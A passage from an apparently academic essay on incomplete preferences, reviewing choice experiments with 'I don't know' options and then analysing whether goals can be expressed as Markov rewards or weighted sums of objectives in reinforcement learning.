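The obvious remedy is to let participants say they don't know. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on a dictionary's "word of the day". One gamble paid $11 if the word three days later was a verb and $9 if it wasn't. Another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each participant compared each of these two gambles with itself and with 24 others. Participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they did not know how they ranked them.

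It is hard to pay people in a way that encourages them to say "I don't know" only when they mean it. If the experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone says "I don't know", some people will say it because they like leaving things to chance. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used each participant's other answers to estimate which sorts of gamble she liked, and based any bonus on what the estimate implied about a choice she had not faced. They left "I don't know" answers out of the estimate, so participants had some reason to answer when they knew their preference and to say "I don't know" when they didn't.

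In this experiment, 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but participants gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who used it did so about three times in 50, and the most undecided participant used it 17 times.

People who say they don't know which option they prefer seem to mean something different from a tie. When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to be undecided between gambles with very different payoffs. This fits the idea that unlike options are harder to rank, although these gambles differed only in how they spread money over two events.

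Someone might be undecided because she is unsure how likely a verb is or how much risk she wants to take. To separate these explanations, Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with new participants and told them the exact probability. The share who answered "I don't know" at least once hardly changed, at 37%, so most of the indecision seems to come from people's tastes.

In another version, they hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as awkward sums, and 76% of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that 39% is a lower bound on how many people have incomplete preferences. But a person who can't work out what a gamble pays may have a clear preference once somebody does the arithmetic. The higher figure is better evidence that people answer "I don't know" honestly than that preferences have more gaps when choices are complicated.

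The figures also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier work, they range from about 10% of participants, in two experiments of the 1980s, to 87%, in a 2015 experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer. Participants in the 2015 experiment compared one gamble with a list of rising sums of money, and could mark any row as "not sure". Someone who is unsure at both £5 and £6, for example, fits the pattern of the small-improvement argument, because £6 is plainly better than £5 but she doesn't prefer either sum to the gamble, or the gamble to either sum. However, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, participants also had to name a single point at which they would switch from the gamble to the money, and only that point affected their pay, so they lost no money by exaggerating the range in which they felt unsure.

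### When people have to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti asked the same people to compare the same pairs without the options "exactly the same" and "I don't know". Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% of strict preferences to 4.0% of forced choices. Part of this increase is due to ties, since the rate for unforced answers is 3.3% when it includes violations involving ties. The remaining difference is small but statistically significant.

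Participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they were free not to answer. The best evidence that these reversals reflect hidden incompleteness is that people most often reversed themselves on the same pairs that other people said they could not rank, with a correlation of about 0.8. The share of participants who reversed at least one preference, 98%, is weaker evidence. Each participant reported roughly 45 strict preferences, so someone who slipped at random 14% of the time would almost certainly reverse at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't rule out random variation.

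Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods, showing students at the University of St Andrews every menu of two to five headsets drawn from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. The wireless one, for instance, came from a little-known brand. One group had to choose from every menu. The other group could answer "I'm not choosing now". This cost them £1 or 50p, depending on the version of the experiment, if that menu was the one that counted and they won a headset. Changing an earlier choice cost much more. About a third of participants paid to postpone, according to Nielsen and Rigotti's review.

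The students who could postpone a choice were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. Those who did postpone scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and among the students who had to choose, indecisive people were more likely to contradict themselves. The difference between the groups seemed to shrink during the session, which suggests that the students who had to choose were working out what they wanted. Some gaps in a person's preferences may therefore exist only because the person hasn't finished thinking, and would close after an hour of considering the options.

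*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment with 273 people and 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Among those who could postpone choosing, 12.6% made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 3.6% of those who could not. People who postpone make fewer choices, which gives them fewer chances to contradict themselves. To test whether this explained the difference, Gerasimou simulated thousands of people choosing at random from only the menus on which each participant had made a choice. Almost none of them were perfectly consistent, so luck on a shorter list of menus is unlikely to explain the result.

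His experiment also uses people's choices to distinguish indifference from indecision. Participants could choose as many items from a menu as they liked, and anyone who chose all of them received one at random. An indifferent person has no reason to mind that or to pay 30p to postpone the decision, whereas an undecided person might. Of those who could postpone, 51% did so at least once and 60% chose everything at least once. In the group that could not postpone, 71% chose everything at least once. The difference between 60% and 71% is on the edge of statistical significance, but it hints that some people who can't rank the options will act as if they were indifferent when they can't postpone the decision.

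Gerasimou also asked which model best described each participant's choices. A utility function was best for 35% of participants and a model with incomplete preferences for 21%, while none of the models fitted the remaining participants well. So even with six similar prizes, a single number per option adequately described the choices of only about a third of participants.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on learning people's moral rules from their answers, argues that a forced comparison treats a choice someone was torn over as expressing the same endorsement as a decisive one.

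### Hesitation with complete preferences

A person who declines to choose may still have complete preferences. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, list other reasons for postponing, such as hoping to learn more or liking to keep one's options open. They also object that Nielsen and Rigotti's procedure gives participants no way to show that they would prefer a coin toss to either gamble. Some people do prefer the coin toss. If the odds are unknown, splitting a stake between two bets is a way of hedging, and someone who likes to hedge can still have complete preferences.

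In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tried to separate the two explanations. Participants compared a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition with lotteries whose odds they knew, and could mix the two. Some mixed over a range of odds, and they can't have been indifferent throughout that range, since a higher chance of winning is always better. Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much people would pay to mix, assuming that someone with complete preferences who mixes to hedge would pay something for it. About half of the participants behaved as the economist Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences predicts. In that theory, a person considers a set of probabilities and prefers one bet to another only if it does better on every one of them.

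Halevy and colleagues wanted a test with weaker assumptions. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered them a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for betting on the larger one. For each shape, a student stated how high the chance of winning a lottery had to be before she would prefer the lottery to a bet on that shape. She could state a range instead of a single figure, and if the lottery's chance of winning fell within that range, she was equally likely to get the bet or the lottery. She also chose one of the two bets or a mixture of them.

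Suppose she states a range from 45% to 55% for both shapes. At 55%, then, she accepts an even mixture of the left-hand bet and a 55% lottery in place of the 55% lottery alone. She accepts the same mixture with the right-hand bet. If her preferences are complete, each mixture must be at least as good in her eyes as the lottery alone. Now assume that she likes hedging, or at least doesn't dislike it, so that mixing two things that are each at least as good as a third gives something at least as good as the third. An even mixture of her two mixtures contains equal parts of both bets. One of the shapes must be the larger, so the two bets together amount to a 50% chance of winning, and the whole package gives

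½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.

She would then have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which is absurd. If her preferences are incomplete, there is no contradiction, since she may have accepted the mixtures only because she could not rank the bet against the lottery.

The students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, or about one in six of all rounds, their answers went beyond what complete preferences of this kind allow. In 53% of all rounds, their answers fitted ordinary expected utility. Defenders of completeness could drop the assumption about hedging, but would then lose their main explanation of why people want to mix. Every student wanted the money and was unsure only about which shape was in fact larger, so the experiment does not concern conflicts of value.

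### Money, health and other people

All of these experiments used money, headsets or gift cards. They show that people sometimes fail to rank options even when the options share an obvious unit, such as dollars. None of them measured how often people would fail to rank a morning at the piano against a morning with a sick friend.

In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives that differed in income, health and social relations. A man who lives on €1,800 a month with middling health and few friends, for example, first considers a life on €900 a month with perfect health and perfect social relations. If he prefers that life, its income drops to €450 in the next question; if he prefers his own, it rises to €1,350. Each answer halves the range of incomes that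 could make the other life as good as his own. The questions stop after ten rounds, when the range is down to one euro, or as soon as he answers "Don't know".

Twenty-six percent of respondents answered "Don't know", most of them within the first few rounds. They took longer over that answer than over others. People in poor health gave it more often, perhaps because a life of perfect health was further from their own. Burone and Decancq conclude that respondents found the trade-offs hard and were not just careless. But some may have been confused, since people who called the questions unclear were also more likely to answer "Don't know". The choices were also hypothetical.

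The other 74% ranked their own life against every alternative they saw, even though the alternatives traded money against health and companionship. This doesn't prove that their preferences are complete, because each person saw at most ten alternatives.

The ranges have consequences for anyone who wants one number per person. If a man prefers his own life to the perfect one on €450 but can't rank it against the perfect one on €900, the income that would make the two equally good may lie anywhere between €450 and the lowest sum at which he definitely prefers the perfect life. Burone and Decancq prove that, under four conditions on how to turn such a range into a number, the number must be

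(1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end,

where α is some weight from 0 to 1. Nothing in the person's preferences fixes α. They then looked for the worst-off tenth of their sample. With α = 0, about 65% of that tenth had answered "Don't know"; with α = 1, only about 20% had. Fewer than half of the people in one group were also in the other.

The widest ranges need careful interpretation because the questions stop at the first "Don't know". The man in the example might have been able to rank his life against a life on €850, but nobody asked him. His true range lies inside the recorded one and may be much narrower, so some of the shift in who counts as worst off comes from how the questions were asked.

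### Scoring the activities of a day

Other researchers have asked people to rate everyday activities instead of choosing between them. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues introduced the Day Reconstruction Method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, record what they were doing in each, and rate how strongly they felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and frustration. Each episode's score is its average positive rating minus its average negative rating. When about 900 employed women in Texas did this, intimate relations and socialising scored near the top, and work and commuting near the bottom.

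A respondent to such a survey would score P, V and O, but her scores wouldn't show whether her preferences are complete, because she would rate each episode separately and never have the chance to say that she can't compare two of them. The scores also measure feelings, as Bentham's utility did, rather than preferences. She may find the visit to her friend draining and still be sure that it was the right way to spend the day.

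White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, asked people how they felt during their activities and how rewarding they thought those activities were. Work and time with children scored relatively low on pleasure, but people thought of them as rewarding, so the order of the activities depends on the question. A person could have a settled overall ranking that takes both pleasure and reward into account, but we can't recover it from the ratings because they don't show how much each matters to her.

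### A common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists think they have found the overall scale in the brain. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) pooled thirteen brain-imaging studies and identified a region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, where activity rises with the value people place on different types of reward. They argue that choosing between types of reward, such as food and money, requires putting them on a common scale, and that this region represents that scale.

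Hayden and Niv (2021) argue against the view that the brain computes value in order to choose in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with researchers' estimates of value, but deny that the brain must therefore compute value. An animal could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. Much of its brain activity would then correlate with value, even though no part of its brain served to represent value.

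In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue on psychological grounds that there is no universal scale. They think people compare options only with respect to some covering value, Chang's term for the respect in which a comparison is made. The covering value a person uses depends on her goals and state at the time. She might compare P with V by asking what a good friend would do, and P with O by asking what she can afford. If so, her choices may not fit into one ranking.

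A brain signal that matched people's choices perfectly would not settle whether they have stable utility functions. Researchers usually find such a signal by fitting values to a participant's choices and then looking for brain activity that correlates with those values, so they already assume that each option has a value. Suppose our pianist can't rank P and V, has to choose in the scanner, and picks P on a whim. Activity in the brain process that led to her choice will favour P, even though she doesn't rank P above V.

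Evidence of a stable utility would have to come from signals over many choices. The signal for V would have to stay above the signal for O and below the signal for P on different days, next to different alternatives and under different descriptions. Even then, it would add little to what her choices show, because a utility function represents consistent choices. The absence of a common currency would not rule out a utility function either, because a brain that worked entirely by rules of thumb could still produce preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

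### Refusing to trade

Some people are offended when asked to put a price on friendship or a child's life. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to trade against ordinary goods, and he calls trading such a value for money a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. In another version, he had to choose which of two boys to save, and participants admired him for taking his time.

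Refusals like these differ from the "I don't know" answers in the earlier experiments. Someone who would not abandon her friend for any sum of money has a firm preference, and a utility function can represent it by giving every outcome in which she keeps her friend a higher number than any in which she abandons him. She would violate continuity only if she also refused to run even the slightest risk of losing him, however large the gain.

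Few people seem to hold to their refusals that strictly. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who had declared a value absolute often gave way when they considered cases where the harm to it was very small or very unlikely. Tetlock reports that some opponents of a market in human organs relented when told that it would save people who would otherwise die and that the poor would get help to take part, which meant that both sides of the exchange involved something sacred.

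Offering people money to accept a compromise can make them oppose it more. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about compromises over issues such as land and the return of refugees. Adding a payment to the deal increased anger and support for violence among people who regarded the issue as sacred. Their opposition softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession that brought them no material benefit.

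Adding a payment to a deal can make it worse if the payment changes what the deal means, for example by turning a compromise for the sake of peace into a sale. This couldn't happen if the payment were just one more good to add to the total. The pianist might refuse $200 from a neighbour who wants her to stay away from her friend, but take a shift that pays $200 because her rent is due. Both offers trade the visit for $200. To represent both choices with one utility function, we have to count the two trades as different outcomes, and we can't tell when to do that from the amounts of money and company alone.

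## Can the value of a sequence of activities be a sum of rewards?

Suppose the pianist can rank every way of spending her Saturday and every gamble over such days, and that a utility function gives each whole day a number. A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward for each step, so a designer who wants the agent to act on the pianist's preferences must divide the day's value among its parts.

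According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the value of a sequence of activities can always be a sum of rewards. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004. It is a strong claim because Sutton applied it to "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving the problem of maximising reward would also solve the problem of building an intelligent machine.

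### Making the hypothesis precise

Bowling and colleagues define each phrase of the hypothesis. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. For example, the phone rings, she answers, her friend asks her to come, and she takes the train. Her goals are her preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories she can bring about.

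She prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the histories it has produced so far to those the other has produced. She may prefer a policy of practising scales every day even if it looks worse than the alternative for a month, provided that it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. If the two policies kept overtaking each other forever, she would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. So this definition can leave two policies unranked even when her preferences over histories are complete. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that this is only one of several ways to derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories.

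The hypothesis is then that, for any such preferences, each step t can be given a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) so that ranking policies by their expected discounted total of rewards gives the same order as her preferences. A step is one observation and the action that follows it. The discount factor still lies between 0 and 1 but can now vary from step to step. If it is always 1, the total is a plain sum. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, and later rewards don't count toward the total.

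### The fifth axiom

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave open how the utility of a history depends on its parts. The further axiom that Markov rewards require is called temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

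Here t·A means t followed by A. Suppose t is a train ride with a factor of 0.9, an afternoon with her friend has a utility of 6, and an afternoon at work has a utility of 1. When the train ride comes first, the difference between these two afternoons must shrink from 5 to 4.5. The difference between any other two afternoons must shrink in the same proportion.

An axiom about preferences can't simply help itself to utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express this condition with gambles:

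1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, which makes each gamble a fair coin toss. In the first gamble, heads brings the train ride followed by the visit, and tails brings work with no train ride. In the second, heads brings the train ride followed by work, and tails brings the visit with no train ride. In both, she is equally likely to get the visit or work, and she has an even chance of the train ride. The gambles differ only in whether the ride delays the visit or work, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them.

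The reward comes from rearranging the first equation:

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

The quantity on each side is the same whatever comes after t, so we can call it r(t), the reward for t. For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this rule to each step of h in turn expresses the utility of the whole history as a discounted sum of rewards. The core of what Bowling and colleagues call the Markov reward theorem is that preferences over lotteries of histories have a representation of this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

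The empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, has a utility of 0. This leaves us less freedom than we had with utilities over whole Saturdays. We can still double every reward, but we can't add 1 to each, because that would favour histories with more steps.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already studied a simpler condition called memorylessness. What has already happened never changes which continuation she prefers, so she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers t·A to t·B. Combined with the four axioms, this condition gives each step a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, which makes what comes later matter more. An undiscounted sum requires a stronger condition.

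### A preference for variety

Many ordinary preferences are not memoryless. Suppose she can fill each of Saturday's two slots, morning and afternoon, with piano practice (P) or a visit to her friend (V). Her hands tire if she practises all day, and her friend gets tired if she stays all day, so she prefers a mixed day, PV or VP, to either PP or VV.

No Markov reward fits these preferences. By the rule above, PV is better than PP only if

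r(P) + γ(P)r(V) > r(P) + γ(P)r(P), so r(V) > r(P).

And VP is better than VV only if

r(V) + γ(V)r(P) > r(V) + γ(V)r(V), so r(P) > r(V).

These requirements contradict each other whatever the discount factors, even if the rewards depend on the time of day. Each comparison holds the morning fixed and varies the afternoon, so the first requires a higher reward for an afternoon visit than for afternoon practice, and the second requires a lower one.

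A utility function over whole days can still represent her preferences. We can give PV and VP a utility of 1 and PP and VV a utility of 0, and use expected utility to rank gambles over the four days. Her preferences then satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They violate only temporal γ-indifference, because she prefers a visit in the afternoon after a morning at the piano, and the piano after a morning with her friend.

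### Remembering the morning

The obvious fix is to include the morning's activity in the description of the afternoon. "Afternoon after practising" and "afternoon after visiting" are then different states, and a visit can have a different reward in each.

Bowling and colleagues' general recipe is to reward each step t with the change it makes to the utility of the history h before it:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

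Suppose that a morning of practice on its own has a utility of 4 and a morning visit has a utility of 5. The full days PP, VV, PV and VP have utilities of 6, 7, 9 and 9. The recipe then gives these rewards:

| Activity | In the morning | In the afternoon, after practice | In the afternoon, after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Visit | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The rewards for PV are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, and the rewards for PP are 4 and 2, which add up to 6. The sum always equals the utility of the whole day, because each reward is the difference between two successive utilities and the intermediate utilities cancel.

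Since the recipe works for any utility function over histories, Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds trivially once rewards can depend on the whole past. But the agent then has to remember that past. If she had ten slots and three activities, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 possible pasts before the last slot. An agent that treated each of them as a separate state would have to learn what to do in all of them, and would rarely meet the same one twice. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute them.

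Markov rewards also make planning easier. Abel and Ho point out that these rewards suit dynamic programming, a method that finds the best last step in each state, uses those answers to find the best second-to-last step, and so on back to the start. The method saves work because many different pasts lead to the same state, so it loses this advantage if every past is its own state.

Often, however, the agent needs to remember very little. If she cares only about which of the three activities she has already done that day, there are just eight possibilities, however many slots the day has. If she wants to have earned between $100 and $150 by the evening, she only needs a running total of her pay. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study agents that carry such a running quantity, which they call a stock. They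 also show that, even with a stock, some objectives require a version of dynamic programming that tracks the whole probability distribution of returns, rather than the ordinary version, which tracks only the average.

The designer still has to know which parts of the past matter. If she leaves the morning out of the state, she can't make up for it by choosing better numbers. She could record the mornings herself and give the rewards listed in the table, but an agent that couldn't see her record wouldn't know whether this afternoon's visit would earn 5 or 2.

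### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had found the same difficulty two years before the Markov reward theorem. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob, and can direct him only by choosing rewards. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of courses of events of a fixed length. The rankings may be partial. For each of these definitions, the authors prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. In the case of acceptable policies, a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. (A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie.)

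One inexpressible task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Bob may go north from every square, or east from every square, but he may not turn. The state records only his position, so a step north from a given square must earn the same reward whether he reached that square from the south or from the west.

Another of their examples has two states with the same two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the ones that take a different action in each state. This has the same form as the preference for variety, with the morning and the afternoon as the two states. If the actions don't affect which state comes next, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two policies that repeat an action, whatever the rewards are, because each pair uses every action once in every state. The acceptable policies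 therefore can't both have higher returns than the other two.

A third example involves a state that Bob never reaches. In the Saturday example, Alice might accept only the policy "visit the friend, and if you are ever at work, refuse extra hours" and reject "visit the friend, and if you are ever at work, accept extra hours". Neither policy takes Bob to work, so both lead to the same events and earn the same rewards.

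Bowling and colleagues trace these failures to different causes. The task with two mixed policies violates temporal γ-indifference, but enlarging the state can fix this. The task with the unreachable state does not fit any version of their framework, because they assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. Two policies that always produce the same history must therefore rank equally.

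That assumption is reasonable if her goals concern only what happens. But she may also care about what she would have done. Her friend might be hurt to learn that she would have left him for double pay, even if nobody ever offers it. No reward for actual events can capture this concern, however much of the past the agent remembers.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation of the environment or task. Under nearly all variations, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures don't depend on contrived cases, but people don't choose their goals at random, so we can't use these figures to estimate how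 often a real designer would run into the problem.

The same paper provides an algorithm that a designer can use to find a suitable Markov reward or prove that none exists. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and needs an exact description of the environment. It can also handle several environments at once, but a task that can be expressed in each one separately may have no single reward that works in all of them.

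### Patience about one thing and impatience about another

An agent may also need memory because it discounts its objectives at different rates. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba) connects this problem with human procrastination. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) develops the result.

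Suppose the friend has recovered and she now visits him only for his company. She is patient about her skill at the piano, which she discounts by a factor of 0.9 a week, and impatient about company, which she discounts by 0.5. Today she gives them equal weight. A Saturday of practice brings 1 unit of skill, and a Saturday with her friend brings 3 units of company. For the Saturday five weeks from now, she values practice at 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the visit at 3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.09, so she plans to practise. If she gives skill and company equal weight again when that Saturday comes, practice is worth 1 and the visit 3, so she visits her friend. If she does this every week, she will always plan to practise on Saturdays two or more weeks away, but visit her friend when they come.

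Each week of delay multiplies the weight of skill relative to company by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. She gave them equal weight at the start, so to follow her original plan after five weeks, she would have to give skill 1.8⁵, or about 19, times as much weight as company. The reward for practice would then depend on how long ago she made the plan, even if the Saturdays were otherwise identical.

Pitis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They assume that her overall preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that she is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for each of her objectives, and that she doesn't abandon a plan merely because time has passed (dynamic consistency). If her objectives have different discount factors, no Markov reward can represent preferences that meet all these conditions.

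The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, shows why. Today she is indifferent between a unit of skill and a unit of company, so their utilities are equal and the difference is 0. If the same week of waiting comes before both, their utilities are 0.9 and 0.5, a difference of 0.4. But under the axiom, the wait can only multiply the original difference by some factor, and 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0.

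Again, the repair requires storing much less than the full past. In Pitis's scheme, the agent stores one extra number per objective, the weight that objective currently has, and multiplies it by the objective's own discount factor at every step. Two numbers are enough for skill and company, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

This consistency is strange for a single person. After ten weeks, company would count for less than a three-hundredth as much as skill, simply because she made her plan ten weeks earlier. She could reasonably avoid this by discounting both objectives at the same rate, so that their relative weight never changes. Pitis also has in mind objectives that belong to different people. The result is more troubling in that case, because a designer who serves a patient person and an impatient one can't just decide that they are equally patient.

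### Goals with gaps

This section has so far assumed completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that can't be compared. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same "currency". They conclude that, if we accept the hypothesis, rewards can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability.

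They are right that the hypothesis excludes incomparability, since every reward function either ranks one of P and V above the other or gives them equal value. But it allows incommensurability, because the theorem requires only her comparisons of whole histories, not a common unit for walks and breakfasts.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it was only meant to hold for preferences that satisfy the axioms. The three authors accept that it holds under the five axioms, and they admit that it doesn't really deserve the name "dogma", since its purpose was to organise research. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), likewise says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

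The reply saves the hypothesis but makes it weaker than Sutton's wording, which covers all goals and mentions no axioms. To defend the original wording, one would have to argue that a set of aims with gaps in it is not yet a goal. This may be a sensible rule for someone designing a machine, which has to do something in every situation, but it is much less plausible for people. Someone can have the purpose of being a good musician and a good friend without having settled every conflict between the two.

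Defenders can't dismiss the gaps as human error either. Bowling and colleagues respond to psychologists' evidence that people depart from the axioms by saying that a person's goals may be rational even if her behaviour in pursuing them is not. That answer applies to someone who knows what she wants and pursues it badly, but not to the participants who said they didn't know which of two gambles they preferred. Those participants were reporting their preferences rather than acting on them.

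In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) look for failures of completeness in biology. Evolution produces species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But completeness concerns the options that one agent has to compare. A grasshopper could have complete preferences over everything it might do even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

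Hamidi and Deacon accept that a reward function can handle priorities that change with the circumstances, as when an animal cares more about food the hungrier it is, because the state can include the circumstances. The same approach works for the preference for variety, but it doesn't fill a gap in the pianist's preferences. If she still can't rank an afternoon at the piano against an afternoon with her friend after taking into account how she spent the morning, adding the morning to the state leaves the two afternoons unranked.

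## When can several objectives be reduced to a weighted sum?

Programmers who want a reinforcement learning agent to pursue several objectives often add them up. In a common test, a simulated robot has to cross a grid quickly without stepping in puddles. It might lose 1 point for every step and 5 for every puddle, so a detour of up to four extra steps is worth taking to avoid a puddle. The robot's score is a weighted sum of two objectives, speed and dryness, with fixed weights of 1 and 5.

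### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from the pursuit of a single reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. They distinguish this claim about the abilities an agent develops from the reward hypothesis of Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, which is about the goals that rewards can represent. They also think rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, because one number can stand for "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences.

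*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is too limited. *Reward is enough* further argues that researchers should study the general problem of maximising one reward, because its solution will also solve special cases such as problems with several objectives. Vamplew and his colleagues argue that the general case is a list of rewards of any length, and that a single reward is the special case in which the length is one.

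They also give the example of animals, which must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. They conclude that no single signal could combine the two. But a reward can depend on how hungry the animal is, so the example seems to count only against fixed weights for pain and hunger.

Their argument about changing preferences is better. Suppose a program plans the pianist's Saturdays and receives one score for each. When her friend recovers and she cares less about visits, the program can't correct its old scores, because it has no record of how much of each score came from music and how much from friendship. It has to learn again from new scores, whereas a program that had recorded the two separately could apply new weights at once. This is a good reason to keep separate records, although they usually take more computation. The argument doesn't show that a single number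 misrepresents what she wants on any particular Saturday.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They can agree if he meant that an agent with many objectives still has to choose one action. In the systems they recommend, the agent receives a list of rewards and a function that converts the list into a single number, which measures how useful that combination is to the user. Both sides therefore use a single number to choose an action, but they disagree about whether to calculate it before or after the agent receives its rewards, and about whether a weighted sum is good enough.

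### A balanced day that no weights select

Suppose the pianist gives each Saturday two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much it helps her music and one for how much it helps her friendship. Practising all day scores 10 for music and 0 for friendship, or (10, 0). Visiting her friend all day scores (0, 10). If she divides the day, she loses time on the train and scores (4, 4). She wants some of both, so she divides the day.

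No non-negative weights select this plan. Let m be the weight on music and f the weight on friendship. The divided day has a total of 4m + 4f and a full day of practice has 10m, so the divided day wins only if f is more than one and a half times m. By the same reasoning, it beats a full day's visit only if m is more than one and a half times f. Both can't be true. If a designer gradually shifts weight from music to friendship, the best plan jumps from practising all day to visiting all day. At the point where those two tie, with equal weights, each has a total of 10m and the divided day has only 8m. (Negative weights can select the divided day, but only by counting music and friendship as bad things, and an agent with those weights would rather stay in bed.)

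Neither alternative Pareto-dominates the divided day, since each is worse in one respect. But on a graph of music against friendship, the divided day's (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, and point out that no linear weighting gives them the highest score. If the pianist lived closer to her friend and the divided day scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it. Fixed weights can therefore produce a balanced choice, but only if balance doesn't lower the scores too much. Even when suitable weights exist, they may be hard to find. In work on agents that avoid harmful side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found that tuning an agent with one objective to behave safely sometimes took much longer than tuning one with several.

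The rule of judging each day by its lowest score, mentioned in the first section, selects the divided day without difficulty:

u = min(music, friendship).

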